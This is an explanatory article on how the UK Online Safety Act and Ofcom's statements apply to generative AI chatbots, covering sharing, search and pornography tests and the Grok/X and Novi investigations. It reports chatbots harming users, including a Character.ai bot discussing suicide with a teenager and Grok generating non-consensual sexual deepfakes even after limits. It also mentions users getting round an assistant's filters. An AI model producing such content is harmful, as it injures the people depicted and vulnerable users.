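# Ofcom's position on whether the UK Online Safety Act covers generative AI chatbots

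## The Online Safety Act and Ofcom's statements on chatbots since 2024

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children. It became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom, which already regulated British broadcasting, telecoms and post, enforces it. The Act's drafters did most of their work before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use, and the Act has no category for them. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a type of service that the Act regulates. Since November 2024, Ofcom has published a series of statements explaining which chatbots it thinks the Act covers.

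### The services and their duties

The Act regulates three kinds of internet service. On a user-to-user service, one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, gives social media platforms, forums and dating apps as examples, and the government's explainer, *Online Safety Act* (2025), adds file storage and instant messaging. A search service is or includes a search engine, which lets a person search more than one website or database. The third kind is a service that itself publishes or displays pornographic images, video or audio. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, a provider whose service belongs to more than one kind must meet all the duties for each. A chatbot could belong to more than one, since the same product may search the web, let users share its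 answers and produce images.

Where the company is based makes little difference. The Act applies if a service has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. It also applies if people in the UK can use the service and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* groups user-to-user and search services as "Part 3 services", after the part of the Act that contains their main duties. The provider must first carry out a risk assessment, which covers how users might encounter illegal content and how the service's design and algorithms add to the danger. It must then take proportionate steps against the risks it has found. A user-to-user service must remove illegal content when it learns of it. The Act also lists priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, intimate image abuse and promoting suicide,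 for which the provider must take proactive measures rather than wait for a report.

If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also prevent them from encountering pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The standard is looser for bullying, hateful material, serious violence and dangerous stunts, where the provider must make sure children's access suits their age.

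The Part 5 duties are much narrower and concern only pornography. Under section 81 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider that publishes pornography must use age verification or age estimation so that children are "not normally able to encounter" it. The method must be "highly effective at correctly determining" whether a user is a child, the source of the phrase "highly effective age assurance". If a chatbot falls under Part 5 but not Part 3, its provider must check ages but has no duty under the Act to address a conversation that encourages self-harm.

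The duties came into force in stages. The dates below come from the government's explainer and its collection page, also titled *Online Safety Act*.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | Part 5 duty to keep children from pornography that a service publishes itself |
| 16 March 2025 | Deadline for Part 3 services to assess the risk of illegal content |
| 17 March 2025 | Part 3 duties on illegal content |
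| 16 April 2025 | Deadline for Part 3 services to assess whether children are likely to use them |
| 24 July 2025 | Deadline for services that children are likely to use to assess the risks to them |
| 25 July 2025 | Part 3 duties on child safety |

Woodhouse dates the start of the age assurance duties for platforms publishing pornography to the end of July 2025. That date fits the Part 3 child safety duties, which cover pornography that users share with each other. But for services that publish their own pornography, section 81 came into force on 17 January, according to the government's explainer. Woodhouse puts full implementation of the Act at mid-2027.

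### What Ofcom does under the Act

Much of Ofcom's early work was writing codes of practice, which describe measures a provider can take to meet its duties. Ofcom consults the public on each draft, and the finished code goes before Parliament. Providers need not adopt the measures. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms*, a provider that follows a code counts as compliant with the relevant duties, while one that takes a different approach must explain how it fulfils them. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the job involved 450 additional people and something like nine major codes. He said Ofcom cannot get to enforcement until it has a code against which to measure a company's response.

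In an update on its investigation into the social network X, Ofcom (2026) said that such cases typically take months and described the process. Ofcom sends the company legally binding information requests, and a company that answers late, incompletely or inaccurately can expect a fine. If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional decision and reaches a final one after the company replies. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face criminal action if they fail to ensure that the company complies with information requests.

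In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a site, which can cut it off from its income or its UK users. Ofcom expects to seek blocking orders only rarely, because the legal threshold is high and blocking affects freedom of expression. It does not resolve individual complaints, but it accepts them and uses them to judge whether a service is doing enough.

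### The open letter of 8 November 2024

Ofcom first set out its position on chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It used "generative AI" to mean models that create text, images, audio and video in response to a user's prompt. Ofcom wrote the letter after "multiple incidents of online harm", and described two of them.

One was the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American boy who had grown attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot was on Character.ai, a platform where users create digital personas and talk to them. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, was suing the company. According to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*, transcripts in her court filings showed that he had talked with the chatbot about ending his life.

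The other case had reached Ofcom the week before. Users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two teenagers murdered her in 2023. Ofcom did not name the platform, but the BBC reported that it was again Character.ai. The company said that it had deleted the chatbots once it knew of them and that it moderated users' creations proactively and in response to reports. Andy Burrows, who runs the foundation set up in Molly Russell's memory, said the episode showed why stronger regulation of AI and of user-generated platforms was urgently needed.

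Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's Interim Group Director for Online Safety, signed the letter. She addressed it to "online service providers operating in the United Kingdom", a much wider group than chatbot companies, since a social network that adds a chatbot, or whose members post AI-generated pictures, must comply with the same law. Her list of what the Act covers included services where users share a chatbot's output or make chatbots for one another, tools that search more than one website or database, and tools that can generate pornography. The clones of the two girls clearly fell within this list, because users had made them on a platform built for sharing such creations.

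None of the duties yet applied, and the letter was mostly a call to get ready. Fussell urged providers to assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, to put proportionate measures in place against it, and to make it easy to report illegal posts and material harmful to children. She then pointed to measures in Ofcom's draft codes that would help:

- a named person accountable for complying with the Act;
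- content moderation that takes illegal posts down swiftly, with enough staff and training to do so;
- highly effective age assurance where a service allows the types of content most harmful to children;
- reporting and complaints processes that people can find and use.

Most of these suit platforms where people post content. The meaning of swift takedown is clear enough for a user-made chatbot in a public library, but less clear for a reply that a chatbot has just written for one person.

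### Later statements and the change of emphasis

On 4 November 2025, Ofcom published *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper on AI search that covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries on Google's results pages. Ofcom included a disclaimer that the paper is not formal guidance and takes no view on whether any specific provider runs a search service within the meaning of the Act. *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, Ofcom's research with members of the public, has a similar disclaimer. Ofcom had told the industry that AI tools which search the web are search services, but it did not specify in either text which products it meant.

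On 18 December 2025 Ofcom published an explainer for general readers, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Most of it restates the letter in simpler terms, but near the end Ofcom wrote that the Act does not cover chatbots that only let people interact with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content.

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom published an update on its investigation into X over sexual deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot. Ofcom put the exclusion under its own heading, "Not all AI chatbots are regulated", and stated more bluntly that chatbots that meet all three conditions are "not subject to regulation at all".

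On 24 November 2026 Ofcom addressed companion chatbots, which are those designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It published survey research, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

The test stayed the same between the letter and the February statement. Because the Act covers a chatbot that meets any of three conditions, readers could already have inferred in 2024 that it leaves out a chatbot that meets none. The law firm Wiggin missed this in *Generative AI and chatbots*, telling clients that the letter "leaves no room for doubt" that the Act covers chatbots and other generative AI. By March 2026 another firm, RPC, was advising in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act.

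Ofcom has not explained why it began to stress the limits. The Grok case is probably part of the reason, since the public was asking what Ofcom would do about images that it said it had only partial power to act on. The political context had also changed. The Secretary of State told a Commons committee on 3 December 2025 that the government would look at how chatbots should be regulated. In both the explainer and the February statement, Ofcom said that it was supporting that work and that any change to its powers was for government and Parliament to decide.

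### The legal standing of the statements

These texts set out Ofcom's reading of definitions that Parliament wrote. They are not law, and Ofcom cannot change those definitions by publishing a letter. Fussell presented her letter as a chance to "remind" providers of what the Act regulates, and lawyers took it that way. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, introduced the letter's examples as cases in which Ofcom "considers" that the Act will apply.

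Ofcom's codes of practice carry more legal weight than its open letter, because a provider that follows a code counts as compliant. A provider that relied on the letter would have no comparable protection. The guidance on Part 5 also carries more weight than the letter, because Ofcom has to produce it. Section 82 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out what the guidance must contain, including examples of age checks that are and are not highly effective. If a dispute over a chatbot came to court, the judge would start from the statutory definitions of a user-to-user service and a search service, and could interpret them differently from Ofcom.

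Ministers, at least, read them the same way, though their reading does not bind a court either. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer of 21 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the Act regulates AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites.

Ofcom's interpretation of the Act matters a good deal in practice because Ofcom decides whom to investigate. A company that thinks the interpretation is too broad can contest it once Ofcom takes action. An overly narrow interpretation is harder to test, because it leads to no fine or decision against a company that anyone could appeal. In February 2026, Ofcom relied on its own interpretation when it announced that it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

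## Which chatbot services the Act covers

The Act covers a chatbot that meets any one of the three tests, on sharing, search and pornography. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told MPs and peers on 4 February 2026 that "question one" is whether a company runs one of the three regulated types of service, and that the type of harm comes after that (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). He also said that chatbots and image generators are new activities that "do not fall squarely" within Ofcom's online safety remit.

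All three tests depend on what a product lets people do. The Act can therefore cover one app but not another built on the same language model, and a company can bring its chatbot under the Act by adding a group chat.

### Sharing with other users

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes a service user-to-user if one user's content "may be encountered by another user". Part 12 of the Act, *Interpretation and final provisions* (2024), defines "content" and "encounter" broadly. Content is anything people communicate through an internet service, publicly or privately, including typed messages, pictures and recorded speech. A person encounters it by reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it.

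Because section 3 uses the word "may", a service can qualify even if nobody has shared anything on it, as long as it has a functionality that allows sharing. It also does not matter how little of the service's content is content that other users may encounter. Ofcom can therefore classify a chatbot by its features, without evidence of how people have used them. The sharing need not be deliberate, according to the law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026). It gives the example of Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta made users' conversations with it public, and the firm thinks this would probably meet the test whatever the users intended.

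In its 2024 letter, Ofcom applied the definition to sites where users share a chatbot's output and to group chats where several people talk to a chatbot at the same time. It also applied the definition to libraries of "user chatbots", its term for chatbots that users create or upload and that other users can talk to. The definition applies whether the chatbot is the main feature of a service or a small part of a social network.

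The library is the least obvious case of the three, because each conversation in it may be private. Suppose one user writes a chatbot persona and submits it to the library, and a second user then talks to the chatbot alone. The first user did not write the replies and may never see them, but Ofcom still treats whatever the chatbot produces as user-generated content. Winston Taylor bases this on section 55, which says that content a user generates includes the output of an automated tool the user has applied. The user does not have to control the tool, so it should not matter that the platform owns the underlying model. On this reading, the first user has generated the replies and the second has encountered them, which is all that section 3 requires.

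A purely one-to-one companion fails the user-to-user test because there is no second user. The person's messages are content that a user has generated on the service, but no other user can see them. Employees who read conversations to check their quality do not count as users, because section 227 excludes the provider's staff and contractors when they act in the course of its business. Winston Taylor gives Replika, an app that offers an AI girlfriend, as an example of a companion that fails the test, and compares it to a game in which players never meet. The firm contrasts it with Girlfriend GPT, which is probably a user-to-user service because its users can share the characters they make. Letting users choose a private companion's name and temperament does not change its status if nobody else can talk to it.

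The Act also exempts services whose users can interact with each other only by email, text message or one-to-one voice call, or only by commenting on or reviewing the provider's own content. A companion app would probably stay exempt if its customers could interact only by reviewing its ready-made characters, but it would lose the exemption if they could publish their own.

### Searching more than one website or database

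The search test depends on the Act's definition of a search engine. Section 229 includes any "service or functionality" that lets a person search some websites or databases, but excludes one that searches "just one website or database". The law firm Winston Taylor calls this somewhat circular, because it defines a search engine as something that lets you search, but thinks its main purpose is to separate general search from the search box on a single website. A shop's help chatbot that searches only the shop's own pages is outside the definition. A specialist tool that searches two medical databases appears to be inside it.

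Ofcom identified two kinds of generative AI tool that qualify as search services under the Act. One kind modifies or adds to an existing search engine's results, for example by placing an AI summary above the links. The other is a standalone tool that provides "live" internet results. Ofcom's example was a tool that answers a health question using current content from health advice websites and patient forums.

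Ofcom's word "live", which does not appear in section 229, distinguishes a chatbot that looks something up from one that answers from what its model learned in training. The training data may have come from a vast number of websites, but the chatbot does not search them when it replies. Ministers make the same distinction. In an answer of 15 December 2025 on Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan described chatbots with search capabilities as "actively searching the live web" and said that the search duties would therefore cover them. The month before, a member of the House of Lords had asked about conversations in which the chatbot makes no online search. Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply for the government (2025), in *Internet*, began with the chatbots that the Act does regulate.

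Although the emphasis has been on the live web, section 229 treats databases the same way as websites. It does not require them to be online in the ordinary sense or open to the public. A chatbot that never visits the web but draws on several collections of documents might therefore be a search engine under the Act's wording, even though ministers have not been describing that kind of chatbot.

#### When another company supplies the search engine

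A chatbot company may pay a search company for results instead of building its own index of the web. Under section 229, a search engine counts as "included" in a service only if the person who controls the engine also controls the other parts of the service. If the search company controls the engine, the chatbot may therefore not be a search service.

Whether the chatbot company or its search supplier is the provider depends on what "control" means. Under section 226, the provider is whoever controls "the operations of the search engine", which are defined as enabling users to make search requests and generating responses to them. A chatbot company could argue that its supplier does both, since the supplier finds and ranks the pages. But the chatbot usually decides when to search, words the query and writes the answer that the user reads, which closely resembles generating the response. The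 case for treating the chatbot company as the provider seems stronger, because the user never deals with the supplier. Winston Taylor regarded the point as unresolved in May 2026.

#### ChatGPT

In its AI search paper of 4 November 2025, Ofcom left open whether ChatGPT was a search service. A week later, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Ofcom official Mark Bunting had described the regulator's approach as "case by case", and that Ofcom accepted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area.

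Ofcom answered much of the question in July 2026, when it published its *Register of categorised services*, a list of the largest regulated services, which have extra duties. Category 2A is for search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users, except some confined to a single topic. Its four entries are Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search and Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook. In a footnote, Ofcom described ChatGPT Search as a search engine included on ChatGPT, "which is therefore a regulated search service". The entry names OpenAI as the provider, so Ofcom must have concluded that OpenAI controls the search engine's operations. A smaller company with a different arrangement could still dispute that it has such control.

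The extra duties that come with the listing apply to ChatGPT's search engine and to search content, meaning what users encounter in or through its results, and not to every ChatGPT conversation. Ofcom added that the entry "does not constitute a finding" that OpenAI must meet these duties for the entire chatbot where the content is not search content. The law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* takes this to mean that the rules apply to the search function and not to the underlying ChatGPT service. Ofcom was more guarded, declining to make a finding about the rest of the chatbot without ruling that it is outside the Act.

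Ofcom's label of "search service" for ChatGPT is also a little surprising. Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service with both a search engine and ordinary sharing between users is a user-to-user service, and section 4 calls it a combined service if the search engine is public. Ofcom used the term "combined service" for Facebook but not for ChatGPT, which suggests that it did not treat ChatGPT as a user-to-user service. Under Ofcom's 2024 letter, however, any chatbot with group chats or a library of user-made chatbots would be a user-to-user service.

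Ofcom planned to publish its full decisions in the months after July, according to its *FAQs* (2026), and these may clarify its reasons. A provider can appeal to the Upper Tribunal within one month of receiving its decision, and an appeal suspends the extra duties until the tribunal resolves it. Ofcom was still assessing a small number of other services. The Act may still cover a chatbot that is not on the register, since a search service with fewer than 7 million UK users has the ordinary Part 3 duties.

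The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets that designation, too, as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information.

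### Producing pornography

The Act defines pornographic content as content that it is reasonable to assume was produced "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". Nudity alone is not enough, so a generator does not produce pornographic content merely by drawing anatomical diagrams or life studies.

Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornography that a provider publishes through an automated tool it makes available on its service. This expressly includes content that the tool generates in response to a user's prompt and that only that user can see or hear, "no matter for how short a time". A chatbot company can therefore count as the publisher of a picture that a user asked for and software made, even if the chatbot is a one-to-one companion whose privacy keeps it out of the user-to-user category.

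Section 79 makes a large exception to Part 5 for content that "consists only of text", even if the text comes with emoji or a GIF that is not itself pornographic. The law firm Bristows reads the section the same way in *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026). A companion that conducts sexual role-play entirely in writing therefore does not trigger Part 5, however explicit it becomes. If the conversation is also private and the companion does not search, the app meets none of the three tests, and its provider has no duty under the Act to find out whether the user is a child.

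The exception does not extend to speech. Section 79 refers to content that is "visible or audible" to the user, and the general definition of content includes oral communications. If a companion app reads the same role-play aloud in a synthetic voice, the audio would seem to count as pornography. An explicit picture sent with the text would also count. For many companion apps, whether they are covered may therefore depend on whether they offer voices and images, and on what their filters allow.

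Ofcom words the pornography test differently from the Act. In both the letter and the later explainer, Ofcom asks whether a chatbot *can* generate pornography, but section 80 applies where a service has such content "published or displayed" on it. Part 5 has no equivalent of the rule in section 3 that a functionality counts even if nobody uses it. The difference in wording hardly matters for a tool sold for making sexual images. A general assistant whose filters normally block them is a harder case. Once one user gets round the filters, the assistant meets both tests, because it can generate pornography and has displayed some. It would be odd if a single failure obliged the provider to check every user's age, but neither Ofcom nor section 80 gives a threshold.

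Part 5 has two other limits that affect chatbots. Pornography that counts as user-generated content falls under Part 3 instead, so a platform's child safety duties cover explicit pictures from a user-made character in its library. Part 5 also has a narrower test than Part 3 for a service's connection with the UK. A risk of significant harm to people in the UK is not enough by itself, which could exclude a foreign image generator with few British users.

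A provider under Part 5 must install an age check, keep a written record of the methods it uses and of how it took users' privacy into account, and publish a summary. Asking users to state their age does not count as age verification or age estimation under section 230.

### Five examples

The table applies the tests to five simplified services, each with enough UK users to come under the Act. The private companion only writes text. Neither version of the assistant lets users share content or produces pornography, and the version "without web search" has no search function at all. An assistant with a search function is still a search service when it gives an answer without searching, although that answer may fall outside the duties.

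| Service | Test met | Duties that follow | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of user-made characters | User-to-user | Part 3 duties on illegal content, and on child safety if children are likely to use it | High: Ofcom described this arrangement in its 2024 letter |
| Private companion, text only | None | None under the Act, even for sexual role-play | High, but explicit audio or images would probably bring in Part 5 |
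| Assistant with web search | Search | Part 3 duties for search services, with extra duties for the largest | High for the service since Ofcom listed ChatGPT Search; lower if another company supplies the search engine |
| The same assistant without web search | None | None under the Act | Fairly high, unless it searches several databases |
| Image generator that can produce nudity | Pornography, if the images are mainly for sexual arousal | Part 5 age checks, written record and public summary; Part 3 duties as well if users can share the images on the service | High for a tool meant for sexual images; uncertain for a general one that normally blocks them |

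## Which chatbot outputs the Act covers, and the Grok and Novi cases

In its statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom wrote that even where the Act covers chatbots, "this does not mean that all content they generate will be regulated". The Part 3 duties apply to an output only if it is user-generated content or search content, and the Part 5 duty applies only if it is pornographic. If an output is none of these, the provider has no duty under the Act to prevent it, remove it or keep it from children.

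### User-generated content

Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is user-generated if a user generated it on the service, or uploaded or shared it there, and another user may encounter it by means of the service. Section 55(4)(a) says the first condition includes the output of an automated tool that the user has applied, so it covers user-made characters.

If someone posts a chatbot-generated picture on a forum, the picture is user-generated content there because a user uploaded it. The rule about automated tools matters more when nobody uploads the output, such as when a chatbot replies in a group chat or a user-made character talks to a stranger.

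A private reply doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody else can see it. Apps with a share button are less clear, partly because Ofcom worded the condition in two ways in its February statement. The main text included images that "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note referred to content "shared by users with each other". The first wording might cover every picture made in such an app, while the second would cover only those that people actually share. The test in section 55 is whether another user "may" encounter the content. The narrower reading seems more natural, because other users can't see a picture in a private chat until its owner shares it.

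#### Chatbots that the platform runs itself

Some social networks run their own chatbot, which posts from its own account. Under section 55(4)(b), a bot counts as a user if the provider does not control it and it interacts with user-generated content. The platform's own bot is therefore not a user, though an independent developer's bot can be. Winston Taylor concludes that the output of accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether software or employees write it. If so, the platform has no Part 3 duty to act on that output, even when it is public. The firm accepts that the bot may belong in the platform's risk assessment, but notes that the Act limits that assessment to risks from regulated user-generated content.

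This conclusion is less convincing where the bot posts only at a user's request. The test in section 55(4)(a) is whether a user applied the tool, regardless of who controls it. Winston Taylor itself makes this point about chatbots that users hire from other companies. Someone who asks a platform's chatbot to undress the woman in a photograph has applied a tool in the ordinary sense of the words. If the result appears publicly, both conditions seem to be met.

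The firm's conclusion looks stronger for a bot that posts unprompted or writes a summary at the top of every discussion, because no user has applied the tool. Even then, the bot's text becomes user-generated content if a user copies it into a post.

### Search content

Section 57, in Part 3 of the Act, defines search content as content that people may encounter in search results or by interacting with them, for example by clicking a link. It does not cover what people find by continuing to browse the website they reach. Search results are content presented "by operation of the search engine" in response to a user's request, which may be text, an image or speech.

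Winston Taylor notes that this definition does not require a third party to have written the content. A summary that a chatbot composes from pages it has retrieved can therefore be search content. The same summary from a social network's own chatbot might fall outside the Part 3 duties if no user had asked for it and no search was involved. Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits "illegal content" on a user-to-user service to regulated user-generated content, but it does not apply that limit to search content.

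Under section 57, search content does not include paid advertisements, content on a recognised news publisher's website, full copies of the publisher's articles or links to them. A chatbot's paraphrase of a news article does not obviously fall within any of these exclusions, so it may be search content even though the link beneath it is not.

Ofcom said in February that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope". Many written replies are harder to classify because they mix sources. A chatbot might retrieve two pages about a medicine and then add a dose that its model learned in training. Section 57 has no rule for deciding whether the search engine presented the dose, and the reader may be unable to tell where it came from.

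### Pornographic content

The Part 5 duty applies even to images that only the requester sees, but its purpose is to keep children from seeing pornography. It does not require the provider to check whether the person in a picture consented, or to refuse the request. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also excludes pornography in search results from this duty, leaving it to the Part 3 duties on search services.

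### Illegal content when nobody intended it

A chatbot output that is user-generated or search content falls under the illegal content duties only if it amounts to an offence. Under section 59, content amounts to an offence if using, possessing, viewing, accessing, publishing or disseminating it is an offence. Many offences also require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to cause harm.

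Section 192 sets out how providers should judge whether content is illegal. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It must use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the provider's size and on whether people or software make the judgement. Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance* sets out the same test. A provider does not need the proof that a criminal court would require, but it does need grounds to infer that someone had the state of mind the offence requires.

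It can be difficult to establish criminal intention when a chatbot produces the words. Suppose a user creates a friendly character and puts it in a public library of characters, and the character later encourages another adult to kill himself. The offence of encouraging suicide requires an intention to encourage or assist it. The character's creator wanted a pleasant companion and never saw the conversation, the company had tried to train its model to refuse requests to encourage suicide, and the law does not treat the model as a person who can commit a crime. If nobody had the required intention, the words are not illegal content, and the platform has no duty to remove them on that basis.

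The Act deals with part of this problem. Section 59(12) provides that the Act's references to conduct do not prevent a bot's content from amounting to an offence. Winston Taylor argues that this covers the conduct but not the state of mind, and that the Act does not expressly settle whose intention counts. Section 192(7), which the firm does not discuss, is more specific. For bot-generated content, it requires the provider to consider the conduct and intentions of whoever "may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or of the actual controller if the provider knows who that is.

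This rule works well for a bot that posts fake investment offers, because the platform can infer that whoever runs the bot means to defraud people, even without knowing who that is. It works less well for a generative chatbot, where the person in control might be the user who wrote the prompt, the creator of the character or the company that runs the model. Section 226(15) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats whoever makes a generating tool available on a service as controlling what the tool generates, but only for identifying the service's provider, and section 192 has no equivalent rule.

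Identifying the controller may not help, because that person may not have intended the reply. Winston Taylor suggests that inferring intent is more convincing when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when AI makes its replies less predictable. That seems right, since someone who writes a script normally knows what it will produce.

Intent is much easier to show when a person has asked for the harmful output. A request to undress someone in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of what the requester wanted. Intent also matters less for sexual images of children, because possessing the image can itself be an offence, whatever the company that made the chatbot intended.

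The problem does not affect the child safety duties in the same way. As Winston Taylor explains, the test for whether content is harmful to children depends on its effect on them, not on who or what created it. A platform that children are likely to use must therefore protect them from a user-made character that encourages suicide, even if nobody intended the encouragement. Adults have no equivalent protection from the same character unless its words are illegal.

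### One kind of image in three settings

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network X and as a standalone service. The table shows how the duties differ when someone asks it for a fake intimate image of a real adult who has not consented. The two standalone examples assume that Grok does not search the internet to make the image and that no other user can see it.

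| Setting | Kind of content | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A user requests a sexual deepfake from Grok and posts it on X | User-generated content | Part 3: X must assess the risk, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering such images, and remove them swiftly when it learns of them. If the image is pornographic, X must also keep it from children |
| A user privately makes an illegal but non-pornographic image in standalone Grok | Neither user-generated nor search content | None |
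| A user privately makes a pornographic image in standalone Grok | Pornographic content that the provider publishes | Part 5: xAI must use highly effective age checks, keep a written record of them and publish a summary |

An intimate image can be illegal without being pornographic under the Act. For example, someone might make a picture to humiliate a colleague, and the picture itself might not suggest that sexual arousal was the main purpose. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. xAI has a duty under the Act only if the image is pornographic, and even then the duty does not protect the colleague, because Part 5 does not require xAI to refuse the request once it has checked that the user is an adult.

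The user may still have committed a crime. Ofcom noted in its 3 February statement that sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to share it, was already illegal even if AI had made the image. Creating or requesting such an image would become illegal on 6 February. Possessing images of children that are intimate or show sexual activity was already an offence. These laws apply to the person responsible and do not make a private image user-generated content.

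If the user later uploads either standalone image to X, it becomes user-generated content there and X has the Part 3 duties. The upload alone does not give xAI those duties for its standalone service.

### The investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about reports that people were using the Grok account to create and share sexual deepfakes, including of children. xAI also replied to Ofcom on 9 January, according to Ofcom's launch notice, and Ofcom asked xAI to clarify urgently how it was protecting UK users. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X.

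According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the investigation initially covered a wide range of Part 3 duties, including assessing the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, protecting users from both, and handling reports and complaints. Ofcom was also examining whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or modified Grok, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). That duty concerns the company's decisions about its service, so Ofcom can investigate it without judging every image separately.

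Two days after the investigation opened, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but said it would continue investigating, as Muvija M (2026) reported for Reuters in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*.

#### The statement of 3 February and standalone Grok

On 3 February, Ofcom explained why its investigation covered X but not xAI. It said it could not investigate standalone Grok over the making of illegal images because of how the Act applies to chatbots. By its account, the Act covers images that a chatbot makes without searching only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom did not say that standalone Grok was entirely outside the Act.

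Ofcom also said it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, summarised the statement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That is too broad, because Ofcom could still investigate xAI under Part 5. It does not appear to have announced such an investigation since.

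The Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI under data protection law on the same day. The investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It does not depend on whether a user shared an image.

#### The narrower investigation since October

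Ofcom continued to gather evidence about Grok on X. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced a "behavioural audit" on 17 February, for which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices during February and March. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, later told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the regulator had not known what Grok "actually" did with nudification until it began investigating.

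On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that, under specific conditions, some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's risk assessment, children's safety and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on them and said it might return to them if it received new information.

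The remaining part of the case concerns deepfakes most directly. To find that X failed in its duties over these images, Ofcom would need to treat them as regulated user-generated content, which could test the arguments about a platform's own chatbot. X might also dispute whether it had reasonable grounds to infer an offence, although the users' requests would be useful evidence on that point.

The changes to Grok may not have solved the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not specify whether this happened on X or in the standalone service, which would affect whether Part 3 applied.

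Ofcom still listed the investigation as open at the start of December 2026. It had not issued a provisional notice by its October update and had promised another update before the end of the year.

### The investigation of Novi

Ofcom opened its investigation into Novi Ltd on 15 January 2026. Novi provides Joi.com, which Ofcom (2026) described in *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* as "an AI character companion chatbot service". The technology law society SCL (2026), in an article with the same title, put Joi.com's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK.

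Ofcom is mainly investigating whether Novi failed to use highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornography. It is also investigating whether Novi failed to carry out a children's access assessment and keep a written record of it. Providers use this assessment to decide whether children are likely to use their service.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns an AI service and pornography, but it cites sections 12 and 36, which are in Part 3 of the Act, not Part 5. Ofcom's programme on age checks initially concentrated on Part 5 and expanded in July 2025 to services that allow user-generated pornography. By using Part 3, Ofcom is treating Joi.com as a regulated user-to-user or search service, most likely the former. Ofcom does not explain on the case page which features led it to that view, but characters that users make for each other would be consistent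 with its 2024 letter.

If Joi.com is a user-to-user service under Part 3, Novi must do more than check ages. It also has wider duties on illegal content and child safety that Part 5 would not impose.

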